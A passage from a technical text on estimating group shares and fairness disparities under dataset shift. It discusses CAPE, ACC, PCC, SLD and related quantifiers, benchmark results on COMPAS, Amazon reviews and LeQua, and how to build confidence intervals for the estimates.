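The measure is zero when there is proportional equality. In the bank example after the shift, the outcome rates have a ratio of 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 and the acceptance rates have a ratio of 0.38 / 0.56 = 0.68, so the measure is 0.18. Reversing the order of the groups changes it to 0.53, so an auditor should state which group comes first.

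A perfect classifier always satisfies proportional equality, but a poor one can too. In the example, a bank could satisfy it by accepting 6% of one group and 3% of the other at random. Using this measure also means accepting recorded outcomes as a fair basis for unequal decisions. If uneven policing has skewed the arrest records, a classifier can satisfy proportional equality by reproducing the skew.

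Ordinary classifiers can violate the measure even without a shift. On random splits of the Adult dataset, one group's rate of high incomes was 36% of the other's, but a classifier trained only for accuracy predicted high incomes for that group at 20% of the rate it predicted for the other. With a version that used a quantifier to match the true ratio, the figure was 38%.

### How CAPE works

Biswas and Mukherjee (2021), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, developed an algorithm called CAPE to achieve proportional equality when outcome rates change. It treats each group separately:

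1. Train a quantifier on the group's old data. They use PACC, under the name "scaled probability average".
2. Draw ten samples from the same data, with outcome rates of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and train a classifier on each.
3. When new data arrive, estimate the group's outcome rate with the quantifier.
4. Run all ten classifiers on the new data, and use the decisions of the one whose acceptance rate is closest to the estimate.

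If the quantifier estimates that 30% of a group would repay, CAPE chooses the classifier whose acceptance rate for that group is closest to 30%. If acceptance rates match outcome rates in every group, the ratio of acceptance rates between any two groups also matches the ratio of their outcome rates.

Biswas and Mukherjee call the difference between a group's acceptance rate and its true outcome rate the prevalence difference. It is at most the quantifier's error plus the distance between the quantifier's estimate and the chosen classifier's acceptance rate. The bank can observe that distance, so only the quantifier's error is unknown. Biswas and Mukherjee also prove a bound that the bank can calculate in advance, but it assumes that each classifier accepts about the same share of people as in its training sample. This assumption is doubtful because, by the acceptance-rate formula, a perfect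 classifier would accept 30% of a group in which 30% would repay, whatever sample the bank had trained it on.

The prevalence difference can be small even when many individual decisions are wrong, because wrongly accepted people can offset wrongly rejected ones. Before the shift in the bank example, a fifth of the decisions are wrong, yet the difference is zero.

On artificial data with a large shift, CAPE was more accurate than a single classifier trained for accuracy. Both groups had an outcome rate of 0.5 in training, and Biswas and Mukherjee then changed the rates to 0.2 and 0.8. CAPE's accuracy was 89% and 91% in the two groups, compared with 86% and 88% for the single classifier.

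### Tests on yearly records

Biswas and Mukherjee also trained CAPE on COMPAS defendants assessed in 2013 and tested it on those assessed in 2014. The recorded reoffending rate rose from 33% to 64% for white defendants and from 49% to 71% for Black defendants. The quantifier estimated the 2014 rates at 59% and 64%, errors of 4 and 6 points. The detailed results below first appeared in a preprint of the paper (Biswas and Mukherjee, 2020). The positive decision is a prediction that someone will reoffend.

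| | CAPE, white | CAPE, Black | Accuracy only, white | Accuracy only, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reoffend | 0.612 | 0.623 | 0.284 | 0.542 |
| False positive rate | 0.461 | 0.380 | 0.132 | 0.259 |
| False negative rate | 0.302 | 0.275 | 0.629 | 0.340 |
| Accuracy | 0.640 | 0.694 | 0.552 | 0.684 |

CAPE was more accurate for both groups and reduced the measure of proportional inequality from 0.376 to 0.082. Another method scored even better on that measure, at 0.056, but wrongly predicted reoffending for over 90% of the people in each group who did not reoffend.

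The rise in reoffending was probably an artefact of ProPublica's error. CAPE's two samples contain 6,087 Black and white defendants, which is much closer to the 6,150 in ProPublica's flawed file than to the 5,271 in Barenstein's corrected one. If CAPE's data came from the flawed file, as these counts suggest, almost half of the 1,809 defendants from 2014 were in the sample only because they had reoffended. Without them, the 2014 rates would be about 34% for white defendants and 41% for Black defendants. The white rate would have barely changed since 2013, and the Black rate would have fallen.

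The test still shows how CAPE copes with a change in outcome rates, since the extra reoffenders had much the same risk scores as the others. It does not show that such large changes occur from year to year. A court that used CAPE to adapt to the false change created by ProPublica's error would have wrongly flagged many more white defendants. CAPE labelled 46% of the white defendants who did not reoffend as future reoffenders, compared with 13% for the classifier trained only for accuracy.

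Biswas and Mukherjee used a US survey of medical care to predict who would use care at least ten times in a year, training on 2015 data and testing on 2016 data. The true rate stayed at 25.3% for white people and fell from 12.4% to 11.7% for everyone else. The quantifier's estimates for 2016 were 27.3% and 12.3%. Repeating the 2015 rates would have been more accurate for white people and almost as accurate for everyone else.

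CAPE nevertheless came much closer to proportional equality than the classifier trained for accuracy, scoring 0.135 against 0.483. There was hardly any shift, so correcting for it can explain little of this improvement. The other classifier predicted high use for only 4% of white people and 1% of everyone else, so it missed about nine in ten of the people who needed that much care. CAPE's main advantage was that it predicted high use for about the right number of people. Biswas and Mukherjee caution that the yearly changes in both data sets may include more than prior probability shift.

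### A conflict with the method for unknown groups

When outcome rates change within groups, an auditor who does not know people's groups generally cannot rely on the assumption behind the earlier procedure with two quantifiers. This within-decision assumption says that the distribution of features does not change among the accepted members of a group or among the rejected members. Group-conditional prior probability shift generally breaks it.

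The accepted members of a group are a mixture of good and bad borrowers:

Pr(X | S = s, Ŷ = 1) = Σ_y Pr(X | S = s, Ŷ = 1, Y = y) Pr(Y = y | S = s, Ŷ = 1)

The first factor stays fixed under the shift, but the second depends on the predictive value, which changes. In the bank example, good borrowers fall from 80% to 63% of the accepted members of group S = 1. If good and bad borrowers have different incomes, the typical income of accepted members also changes. Both assumptions can hold only if the outcome rates stay the same or if, within each group, good borrowers resemble bad ones among both the accepted and the rejected.

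The resulting error can be small. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the group classifier is more likely to assign people in financial trouble to group S = 1. It correctly assigns 60% of that group's good borrowers and 90% of its bad ones to S = 1, but also wrongly assigns 5% of the good borrowers and 25% of the bad ones in group S = 0 to S = 1. These rates are the same for accepted and rejected people.

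| | Share of accepted | Share of rejected | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth after the shift | 0.404 | 0.585 | −0.180 |
| ACC, error rates from before the shift | 0.428 | 0.604 | −0.176 |

ACC overestimates both shares by about 2 points, so the errors nearly cancel in the disparity. They cancel less well for a lender that accepts 95% of good borrowers and 50% of bad ones. With the same shift and group classifier, the true disparity is −0.135 and the estimate is −0.117.

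Splitting people by true outcome as well as decision removes the error. Among accepted good borrowers from the same group, the distribution of features stays the same under the shift, because the loan classifier selects the same part of an unchanged population. The auditor therefore needs four quantifiers, one for each combination of decision and outcome. In the example, with 1,000 applicants from each group, the bank accepts 720 good borrowers and 220 bad ones. ACC with separate error rates would estimate that 240 of the good borrowers and 140 of the bad ones belong to group S = 1. That is 380 of the 940 accepted applicants, or 40.4%, which is correct.

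The within-decision assumption can also hold when equalized odds is not stable. In the earlier example of the online tool, half of the group's members who would be rejected do not apply, which satisfies the assumption. If the bank previously accepted 80% of the group's good borrowers and 20% of its bad ones, it now accepts 89% and 33% of those who still apply. These rates have changed, but the share of accepted members who repay remains 80%. An auditor therefore has to know why the population changed before assuming that either measure will stay fixed.

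In lending, splitting by outcome works only for accepted applicants, and only once their loans have run long enough to show the outcome. The missing outcomes of rejected applicants also affect the methods for known groups, which need true and false positive rates from old data. If the bank knows outcomes only for people its current classifier accepted, both rates are 100%, and ACC divides by their difference, which is zero. The bank would need outcomes for people the classifier would have rejected, perhaps from a period when it lent more freely. Hospitals can avoid this problem if they test everyone for the disease, whatever the model predicted.

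## Other kinds of shift and larger benchmarks

In the tests on income, recidivism and credit data, the researchers changed the groups' shares by random sampling, which kept the distribution of features within each group the same, as the corrections require. To test what happens when that condition fails, González and colleagues created several kinds of shift and compared six ways to estimate a class's share: CC, PCC, ACC, PACC, SLD and DyS. DyS generalises HDy by allowing other measures of the distance between histograms. No method was robust to every kind of shift.

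### Why a correction can do harm

Suppose a bank guesses applicants' group membership from whether they live in the old town or the suburbs. Members make up 70% of applicants in the old town and 10% in the suburbs. The auxiliary set has 500 people from each area, so 400 of its 1,000 people are members. The group classifier labels everyone from the old town as a member, which gives t = 350/400 = 0.875 and f = 150/600 = 0.25.

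The bank then opens a suburban branch, and only 200 of its next 1,000 applicants come from the old town. If each area's applicants have the same make-up as before, 140 + 80 = 220 of the 1,000 are members. This is covariate shift, because the distribution of features has changed but the probability of membership given the features has not.

| | Group's share of applicants |
|---|---|
| Truth | 0.22 |
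| CC | 0.20 |
| PCC | 0.22 |
| ACC | −0.08, clipped to 0 |
| SLD | 0 |

PCC is exact because its probabilities of 0.70 and 0.10 are still correct. ACC fails because it assumes that the classifier still labels 25% of non-members as members. Most non-members now come from the suburbs, so the true rate is 60/780, or about 8%, and t has fallen to 0.64. SLD fails for the same reason. Under its assumption, 25% of applicants would receive the label even if none were members. Only 20% do, so its estimate falls to zero.

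Suppose 400 of the 1,000 applicants come from the old town. PCC estimates the group's share at 34% and ACC at 24%. PCC is right if the proportion of applicants from each area has changed but the group's share within each area has not. ACC is right if the group's overall share has changed but its members are spread across the two areas as before. The applicants' addresses are the same in both cases, so the bank needs other information to choose between the estimates.

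Knowing whether the class causes the features or the features cause the class can help in choosing a method. González and colleagues note that prior probability shift fits problems where the class produces the features, as flu produces a fever, while covariate shift fits problems where the features produce the class. Income does not determine a person's sex or race, which is some reason to prefer ACC or SLD when group membership is unknown. But income and debts affect whether someone repays a loan, so a bank that knows its applicants' groups but not their outcomes may get better estimates by averaging predicted repayment probabilities. This is only a starting presumption, since the new branch caused covariate shift even though the class was group membership.

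### Training on electronics, testing on books

González and colleagues had the methods estimate what share of Amazon product reviews were favourable, meaning they had four or five stars. Each training set had 5,000 reviews and each test sample had 500. To create covariate shift, they changed the proportions of book and electronics reviews, which use different words. They call the shift "pure" when the favourable share stays the same and "mixed" when it changes too.

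The table gives the mean absolute error when half of the training reviews are favourable. In the last two columns, the training reviews are all for electronics and the test reviews are all for books. Where the favourable share changes, it rises to 75% in the test reviews. The test's design determines the baseline's errors.

| | Nothing changes | Only favourable share changes | Only products change | Both change |
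|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.014 | 0.068 | 0.107 | 0.231 |
| PCC | 0.009 | 0.098 | 0.065 | 0.213 |
| ACC | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.147 | 0.225 |
| PACC | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.109 | 0.190 |
| DyS | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.142 | 0.188 |
| SLD | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.200 | 0.236 |
| No-shift baseline | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

When only the favourable share changes, SLD is among the most accurate of the six methods. When only the products change, PCC is the most accurate, as theory predicts, and SLD is the least accurate. But the favourable share stays the same in this case, so repeating the old share would have been exactly right. When both change, every method is nearly as inaccurate as the baseline.

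The classifier's error rates explain ACC's failure. The reported errors fit a classifier that recognises about 86% of favourable reviews when the products stay the same, but only about 65% of favourable book reviews after training on electronics. Its false positive rate is about 14% in both cases. If half of the book reviews are favourable, CC gives 0.39. ACC still uses t = 0.86 and returns (0.39 − 0.14) / (0.86 − 0.14), or 0.35, which is 15 points too low.

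SLD treats the drop in the PCC estimate, from 0.50 to about 0.43, as a fall in the share of favourable reviews, and its later rounds lower the estimate to about 0.30.

PCC is not exact either, because a classifier trained only on electronics has learned little about the words in book reviews. González and colleagues cite a theoretical result that PCC requires every kind of case in the target set to be possible in the training data. A bank would break this condition by opening a branch in an area that no one in its auxiliary set comes from.

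Less extreme changes cause much smaller errors. If the share of book reviews rises by 50 percentage points instead of 100, while the favourable share again rises from 50% to 75%, PACC, DyS and SLD are off by about 3 points and PCC by 11. The error also depends on the direction of the change. When the features and the class shares both change, SLD is off by 24 points for a classifier trained on electronics and tested on books, but by 9 points for the reverse. González and colleagues therefore recommend PCC only when class shares are unlikely to change much, and prefer SLD or PACC when the features and the shares both change.

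A correction for covariate shift can instead reweight the labelled cases. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) applies this idea to records linked in a network. It builds on a version of ACC that measures the error rates with more weight on labelled cases that resemble the target set. In the bank example, people from the old town would get a weight of 0.4 and people from the suburbs 1.6. ACC would then use t = 0.64 and f = 0.08, and return the correct 22%. The paper extends the weighting to KDEy and finds that weighted KDEy outperforms earlier methods on network data. But the bank still has to know what kind of shift it faces. With 400 applicants from the old town, weighted ACC would return 34%, the same as PCC, even if prior probability shift had made 24% the right answer.

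### Changes in hidden subgroups

The makeup of a class can also change, which González and colleagues call local covariate shift. They give the example of marine biologists who estimate the shares of broad classes of plankton from photographs. When a class becomes more common, often only one of its species has multiplied, so the typical member of the class looks different.

Racial categories can contain subgroups too. BISG, for example, has a single category for Asian Americans. Suppose a group classifier recognises 90% of one subgroup and 50% of another, and wrongly labels 10% of everyone else as members. A bank has 100 applicants from each subgroup and 800 others, so t averages 0.70. If 200 more people from the second subgroup apply, the group's true share rises from 20% to 33%. The classifier labels 320 of the 1,200 applicants as members, so ACC estimates the share as (0.267 − 0.10) /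 0.60, or 28%, and misses more than a third of the increase.

To simulate this kind of shift, González and colleagues changed only the number of favourable book reviews and kept the proportions among all the other reviews fixed. ACC, PACC, DyS and SLD were less accurate than under prior probability shift. CC and PCC were more accurate, but only by luck. Both methods overestimated the share of favourable reviews when it was low. Most of the favourable reviews in those samples were for electronics, which the classifier was less likely to recognise as favourable, and this offset part of the overestimate.

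If the bank knew the subgroups, it could treat each as a separate class and add up the estimates. The shift would then be ordinary prior probability shift. This approach requires an auxiliary set that records the subgroups and a classifier that can tell them apart.

### When the definition of a group changes

Suppose 40% of applicants chose group S = 1 on an old form, and a quarter of that group would choose "mixed" on a new form that offers it. The applicants' features are the same as before, so ACC, PCC and SLD would all still estimate the group's share at 40%, though only 30% would choose it now.

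González and colleagues created this kind of concept shift by moving the cutoff between favourable and unfavourable reviews, using equal numbers of reviews at each rating from one to five stars. If three stars count as favourable in training but not in testing, the true share of favourable reviews falls from 60% to 40%. The mix of reviews stays the same, so a method that works well without shift will still estimate about 60%. With the largest change, from two stars and above to five stars only, the error should be about 60 percentage points. Every method became less accurate as the training and testing cutoffs moved further apart.

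Errors can cancel here too. When half of the training reviews and three quarters of the test reviews were favourable, PCC underestimated the share by about 15 points. A stricter definition of "favourable" in the test data pushed its estimate up relative to the true share, which reduced the error. González and colleagues warn against crediting a method when its errors happen to cancel.

### The artificial prevalence protocol

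Most tests of quantifiers use the artificial prevalence protocol, which George Forman proposed in 2005. The researcher chooses a series of prevalences, such as 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, and draws test samples at random within each class to match them. Some researchers also vary the training prevalence. With several classes, researchers usually pick the shares at random so that every combination is equally likely. In their fairness experiments, Fabris and colleagues applied a similar procedure separately to accepted and rejected people.

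Critics object that the protocol creates implausible shifts and that the average error gives these as much weight as small shifts. The fairness experiments have the same weakness.

The alternative is to use dated records and let the class shares change naturally. González and colleagues cite two studies that did so, one of them on plankton, and give three reasons why few others have. Suitable data sets are rare and expensive to create. They often yield too few test samples for statistically significant conclusions. The class shares may also change very little, as they did in one of the two studies.

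An auditor can partly answer the objection by looking only at the results for small changes. In the tests of prior probability shift by González and colleagues, SLD's error was about 1.4 points when the favourable share did not change. When the share changed by 10 points, SLD's error was about 1.6 points, while the baseline's would have been about 10. SLD therefore helps even when the change is only a few points, given 5,000 labelled reviews and informative text.

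Random sampling also keeps the distribution of features within each class the same, and the protocol has this limitation even when it is restricted to small changes. The fairness experiments share it.

### Twenty-four methods on forty data sets

*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) compares 24 methods on 40 data sets using this kind of sampling, varying both the training and the test prevalence over more than five million runs. The data sets include Adult and the Taiwanese credit card data from the fairness experiments, but the classes are income and default instead of sex.

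Two of the most accurate methods did not appear in the fairness experiments. Median sweep applies the ACC correction at many cut-offs, discards those where t − f is below 0.25, and takes the median of the remaining estimates. Friedman's method resembles PACC but replaces the average probability with the share of people whose probability exceeds the class's share of the training data. Schumacher and colleagues add the errors for the two classes, so the table gives half their figures, which is the average error in one class's share.

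| | All 40 data sets | Adult | Credit card default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman's method | 0.051 | 0.009 | 0.032 |
| Median sweep | 0.053 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| PACC | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| DyS | 0.057 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| SLD | 0.067 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| ACC | 0.139 | 0.020 | 0.194 |
| PCC | 0.241 | 0.222 | 0.321 |
| CC | 0.265 | 0.234 | 0.377 |

These results partly agree with the fairness experiments. CC and PCC do badly under large shifts, and PACC is more reliable than ACC. However, SLD is not the most accurate method overall here, because it fails badly on a few data sets. On a data set about diamonds, its error is 11 points, compared with 2 for PACC. On some of the harder data sets, such as records of solar flares and Turkish students' course evaluations, SLD has the lowest error of all. This fits its advantage on COMPAS and CreditCard, where the features were weak proxies for race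 and sex.

HDy also appears to do poorly in this comparison, with an average error of 0.112, but the version tested here uses predicted labels instead of a histogram of probabilities. DyS is closer to the version of HDy used in the fairness experiments.

The errors on Adult are much smaller than those in the fairness experiments, where SLD was off by about 5 points and ACC by 10. Those experiments measured a disparity, which depends on two estimated shares, and the features in Adult may predict income better than they predict sex. An auditor therefore should not expect an error of 1 point just because a method achieved that on a benchmark.

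Schumacher and colleagues also tested classifiers trained to count well without a correction. Tasche had doubted the value of such methods, although two earlier sets of experiments had found them at least comparable with corrected methods. Schumacher and colleagues' larger comparison supports Tasche's doubts. Two support vector machines trained for counting had average errors of 21 and 29 points, compared with 26 for CC. Decision forests trained for counting had an error of 27 points, which fell to 15 with the ACC correction.

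The ranking changes with three to five classes. SLD and a method based on distances between individual cases each put about 14% of cases in the wrong class overall, as does the version of PACC that solves for all the classes together. PACC's figure rises to 24% when it estimates each class against all the others, and the figure for median sweep, which also works one class at a time, is 22%. SLD and the distance method were among the methods least affected by small training sets.

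### The LeQua competition

LeQua is a public competition for quantification methods. *An Overview of LeQua 2024* (Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, 2024) describes its second edition, which again used Amazon reviews. In one task, entrants trained on 5,000 reviews, 78% of them favourable, and then estimated the share of favourable reviews in each of 5,000 samples. Repeating the training share for every sample would have given an average error of about 33 percentage points. In another task, entrants estimated the shares of 28 product categories. Both tasks used the artificial prevalence protocol.

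The table compares the organisers' baseline methods with the winning entries in the two tasks. As in the search tests, relative error gives more weight to small classes.

| | Favourable share, absolute error | 28 categories, absolute error | 28 categories, relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW team | 0.021 | 0.0127 | 1.08 |
| University of Oviedo team | did not enter | 0.0210 | 0.92 |
| KDEy | 0.020 | 0.0137 | 1.20 |
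| SLD | 0.021 | 0.0134 | 1.16 |
| PACC | 0.024 | 0.0155 | 1.19 |
| ACC | 0.026 | 0.0164 | 1.35 |
| CC | 0.080 | 0.0166 | 2.31 |
| PCC | 0.102 | 0.0193 | 2.68 |

SLD outperforms PACC, which outperforms ACC, as in the fairness experiments. But with two classes, the leading methods differ very little. The UNSW team combined DyS with several classifiers and took the median estimate, which was no more accurate in absolute terms than KDEy alone. Using any of these corrections instead of CC reduced the error by at least two thirds.

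With 28 categories, which method ranks first depends on the error measure. The Oviedo team trained a neural network to minimise relative error, using whole samples with known shares instead of individual labelled reviews. It had the lowest relative error, but its absolute error was higher than PCC's. The absolute errors look small only because the average category holds 3.6% of reviews. SLD put about 19% of reviews in the wrong category overall.

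The competition also shows that tuning PCC for large shifts can make it less accurate when there is no shift. The organisers chose each classifier's settings to minimise error over samples with widely varying shares of favourable reviews. CC and PCC were then most accurate when about half of the reviews were favourable, instead of at the training share of 78%. The same kind of tuning probably explains why PCC had an error of 11 points with no shift in one of the tests by González and colleagues. In the fairness experiments, PCC matched the baseline when nothing had shifted, but a bank that tunes it for large shifts can lose that accuracy.

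Another task combined covariate shift with changing class shares. In the training data, 90% of the reviews were for books and 10% for electronics. Both this mix and the share of favourable reviews varied in the test samples. The winning team, from the Lamarr Institute, searched for the most likely class shares, as SLD does, but added a penalty that pulled the estimate towards equal shares. Its success fits González and colleagues' finding that such methods remain useful when both the features and the class shares change, as long as the features do not change too much.

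### Shifts that nobody designed

LeQua's remaining task used naturally occurring samples. Entrants estimated how many of a product's reviews had each number of stars. The test set had 5,000 products with 200 reviews each. Better products receive more stars, so the share of reviews at each rating varies between products without the organisers intervening. The organisers classify this as prior probability shift, but the features within each class probably change too, because a five-star review of a novel has few words in common with a five-star review of a kettle.

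In natural samples, most products have high average ratings, so a simple average of the errors mainly reflects how well a method handles them. The organisers therefore also divided products into bands by average rating and gave each band equal weight. A similar approach could help with audit data, where most years or branches may resemble one another and the few unusual ones matter most.

Biswas and Mukherjee also used real yearly records, but only to estimate outcome rates within known groups. The one large change in those records was probably a data error.

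Some fairness benchmarks include larger differences between data sets, but these are not changes in a population over time. For *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100,000 images of faces in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They criticise earlier benchmarks for creating shifts by splitting a single data set. In their benchmark, the link between sensitive attributes, such as sex or race, and other labels varies substantially between styles, so a classifier that treats groups similarly on photographs may not do so on sketches.

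This variation combines changes in style, in the people shown and in the method of collection. The photographs show celebrities and come from an existing collection, while most of the sketches come from web searches. The benchmark tests how well classifiers perform on a new style, not how well a quantifier can recover unknown group shares. Human annotators labelled every image, so a researcher could test a quantifier by hiding the group labels in one style, estimating that style's group shares using images from another, and comparing the estimates with the annotations.

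## Confidence intervals, assumption tests and worst-case bounds

Benchmark studies can average a method's error over thousands of samples because the researchers know the true shares. A bank has a single estimate and doesn't know the true share. Its estimate can be wrong for three reasons. By chance, the group classifier may label more or fewer of this year's applicants as members than its error rates imply. Those error rates are also uncertain, because the bank measured them on a small auxiliary set. And the shift assumption behind the correction may be false. Collecting more data reduces the first two errors, but if the classifier's error rates have changed since the bank measured them, it doesn't remove the resulting bias.

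### An interval for one share

Suppose again that the bank accepts 400 of 1,000 applicants and that the group classifier labels 20.5% of them as members. The standard error of CC, which is the typical size of its chance error, is:

√(0.205 × 0.795 / 400) = 0.020

ACC divides by t − f, which is 0.70 here, so its standard error is 0.020 / 0.70 = 0.029. If the bank knew t and f exactly, a 95% confidence interval would extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate of 0.15, from 0.09 to 0.21.

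The formula for ACC's variance adds a term for the error in each rate. Suppose the auxiliary set has 500 members and 500 other people, as before, and the bank would accept 111 of the members and 233 of the others. The standard error then rises to 0.038, and the interval widens to between 0.07 and 0.23. Vaz and colleagues prove that the errors of ACC, PACC and other ratio estimators follow a bell curve in large samples, which justifies building the interval this way.

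### From two shares to a disparity

The disparity depends on the group's share of the rejected applicants as well. In the example, it moves by 1.445 points for each point of error in the share of accepted applicants and by 0.877 points for each point of error in the share of rejected ones. The two errors are independent because they come from different people, so with exact error rates the standard error of the disparity is:

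√((1.445 × 0.0288)² + (0.877 × 0.0277)²) = 0.048

| | Estimate | Standard error, exact t and f | Standard error, estimated t and f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted | 0.150 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| Share of rejected | 0.350 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Disparity | −0.244 | 0.048 | 0.063 |

When the error rates are estimated, the 95% confidence interval for the disparity runs from −0.37 to −0.12. The bank can conclude that it accepts the group less often, but the gap could be anywhere from 12 to 37 percentage points.

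For a small group, the bank can't reliably estimate even the direction of the disparity. The earlier group makes up 2% of both the accepted and the rejected applicants, and its true disparity is zero. The standard error of its estimated share of accepted applicants is 0.023, more than the share itself. Dividing by the group's size magnifies that error, so even with exact error rates the disparity has a standard error of about 36 points. The bank would need roughly 50,000 applicants to reduce it to 5 points, and the error in f would remain. These figures are rough because the formula becomes unreliable when the error is as large as the share, but any valid interval would contain most of the possible disparities.

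### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

Bootstrapping replaces the formula with resampling. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, use it as follows:

1. Draw a new labelled set at random from the old one, allowing repeats and keeping the numbers of members and non-members the same.
2. Draw a new target set from the old one in the same way.
3. Correct the estimate again with the new sets.
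4. Repeat 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 90% of the estimates.

A bank can get a confidence interval for the disparity by resampling accepted and rejected people separately and recomputing the disparity each time. This interval accounts for the division by the group's size without approximating it.

BayesianCC, a Bayesian version of ACC that Ziegler and Czyż proposed in 2024, initially treats every value of p, t and f between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then gives more weight to combinations that are more likely to produce the observed numbers of labels. This helps when ACC returns an impossible value, such as the −3% in the earlier case where the classifier labels 8% of applicants as members. In that case, with 1,000 applicants and an auxiliary set of 400 members and 600 non-members, BayesianCC would give a 90% interval from about 0% to 3%, so the bank would not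 conclude that the group was absent.

Igiraneza and colleagues wanted to track how common drug resistance was among virus samples. Their own method, Precise Quantifier (PQ), uses the classifier's probabilities. It sorts them into eight bins with equal numbers of labelled cases in each. If a share mₖ of members and a share nₖ of non-members fall into bin k, and the group's prevalence is θ, a person in that bin belongs to the group with probability:

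θmₖ / [θmₖ + (1 − θ)nₖ]

PQ draws thousands of combinations of θ, mₖ and nₖ that fit both data sets, and for each one it draws the number of members in every bin of the target set. Its interval therefore describes the bank's actual applicants, whereas an ordinary confidence interval describes the wider population they came from.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true value over repeated samples, so a 90% interval should have a coverage of 90%. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, measured coverage on simulated data with a single feature that follows a bell curve in each group. The target set had 500 people drawn from a population with a true prevalence of 20%, and the classifier was accurate. Its error rates were either known exactly or estimated from a sample of 33 members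 and 67 non-members. The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals over 100 runs.

| | Exact error rates | Estimated rates, treated as exact | Estimated rates, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 92% | 69% | 95% |
| Median sweep | 87% | 66% | 91% |
| Maximum likelihood (SLD) | 92% | 75% | 92% |

If a bank ignores the error in t and f, its confidence intervals would miss the true prevalence about three times as often as it expects. The bootstrap restored the coverage, but its intervals were 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide.

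Formulas can work just as well if they include that error. Vaz and colleagues tested theirs on five data sets with 300 labelled cases each. Their 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time in every setting but one, where they did so 94% of the time.

An interval with good coverage can still be too wide to be useful. Tasche weakened the classifier so that it scored a random member above a random non-member 76% of the time instead of 96%. With exact error rates and 500 people, this widened the maximum-likelihood interval from 7 to 15 percentage points. With 100 labelled people instead of exact error rates, and a target set of 50, the interval was 47 points wide, which led Tasche to call the task "rather hopeless".

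Some methods also gave intervals that were too narrow. With the same weak classifier and small samples, the intervals from an eight-bin version of HDy contained the true prevalence 77% of the time when it was 20%, and 62% of the time when it was 5%.

Tasche also tested a bootstrap method by Daughton and Paul that corrects each predicted label using the probability, estimated from the labelled data, that a person with that label belongs to the group. That probability changes with the group's prevalence. When the group made up 33% of the labelled people and 20% of the population being estimated, the intervals' coverage was at least 93%. When it made up 67% of the labelled people, coverage fell to 22% or less, and the average estimate was almost double the true 20%. An auditor therefore cannot rely on an interval method just because it worked under a smaller shift.

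Igiraneza and colleagues compared PQ with 11 other methods on simulated data, HIV records, product and film reviews, and the LeQua samples. PQ, which handles only two groups, usually gave the narrowest intervals without losing coverage, and SLD with a bootstrap came second. In the simulations, PQ had an advantage when the classifier was accurate and the labelled set was more than half the size of the target set. SLD was at least as precise as PQ on two review collections with 250 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones. SLD's estimates were also closer to the truth on the review and LeQua data, so the narrowest intervals did not always come from the most accurate method.

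### Intervals from miscalibrated probabilities

Igiraneza and colleagues also deliberately inflated the classifier's probabilities by adding a constant of up to 5 to their log-odds. Adding 2 turns a probability of 0.50 into 0.88, and adding 5 turns it into 0.99. The order of the cases stays the same, so the classifier separates the groups as well as before.

HDy, DyS and a version of PQ with equal-width bins gave wider intervals, but these contained the true value less often. When most probabilities fall in the top bin, the histograms of members and non-members look much the same. KDEy also lost accuracy and coverage. ACC and BayesianCC became less precise when the distortion was extreme, but they kept their coverage. The standard version of PQ was unaffected because it sets its bin edges by the order of the labelled cases. SLD also performed well, probably because the researchers had recalibrated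 its probabilities on 1,000 labelled cases, so a bank with a much smaller survey could not count on the same result.

### Testing whether the group's share has changed

The tests on income, recidivism and credit data showed that a needless correction adds noise, so a bank may want to check for a shift before correcting for one. Under prior probability shift, the share of people whom the classifier labels as group members changes only if the group's actual share does. The bank can therefore check for a shift by comparing the labelled share in the auxiliary and target sets.

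When the group's share falls from 40% to 15%, the strong proxy in the earlier example labels 38% of the auxiliary set and 20.5% of the target set. With 1,000 people in each set, the difference is almost nine times its standard error. The weak proxy, with t = 0.55 and f = 0.45, labels 49% and 46.5%, a difference of only 1.1 standard errors. The test would probably miss the 25-point fall, so a non-significant result from a weak proxy is poor evidence that nothing has changed.

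### Testing the assumption itself

Comparing labelled shares takes prior probability shift for granted. Vaz and colleagues offer a test of their weaker assumption, under which only the classifier's output, g(x), has to keep its distribution among members and among non-members. As in HDy, the outputs in the target set must then be a mixture of the two old distributions. With F for the cumulative distribution of g(x), some p between 0 and 1 must satisfy:

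F(target) = pF(members) + (1 − p)F(non-members)

The test has four steps:

1. Find the mixture closest to the target set, and record the remaining distance. The distance can be the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.
2. Estimate the group's prevalence and draw a smooth curve for each group's outputs.
3. Simulate many labelled and target sets from these curves, so that the assumption holds in each, and measure the distance again every time.
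4. Reject the assumption if few simulated distances are as large as the real one.

In the three-bin histograms used earlier to explain HDy, the middle bin held 30% of members and 20% of non-members, so any mixture of the two must have between 20% and 30% there. If 50% of applicants fall into the middle bin, no prevalence can produce that share. This test needs probabilities or scores, because with labels alone, any labelled share between f and t fits some prevalence perfectly.

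In simulations by Vaz and colleagues, the test wrongly rejected a true assumption about 5% of the time, as intended, and detected most violations. However, it can miss a violation that makes non-members' outputs look like those of members. In one simulation, the classifier's output averaged 2 for members and 0 for non-members in the labelled data, and 60% of the target set were members. If the non-members' average in the target set also rises to 2, their outputs look exactly like those of members. The test then finds a perfect fit at a prevalence of 100%, and the ratio estimator also returns 100%.

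The test can also miss less extreme changes. It would not detect the effect of a new form that adds "mixed" as an answer, because nobody's features change. It also could not show whether ACC or PCC was correct for the applicants from the old town and the suburbs.

### What new group data can add

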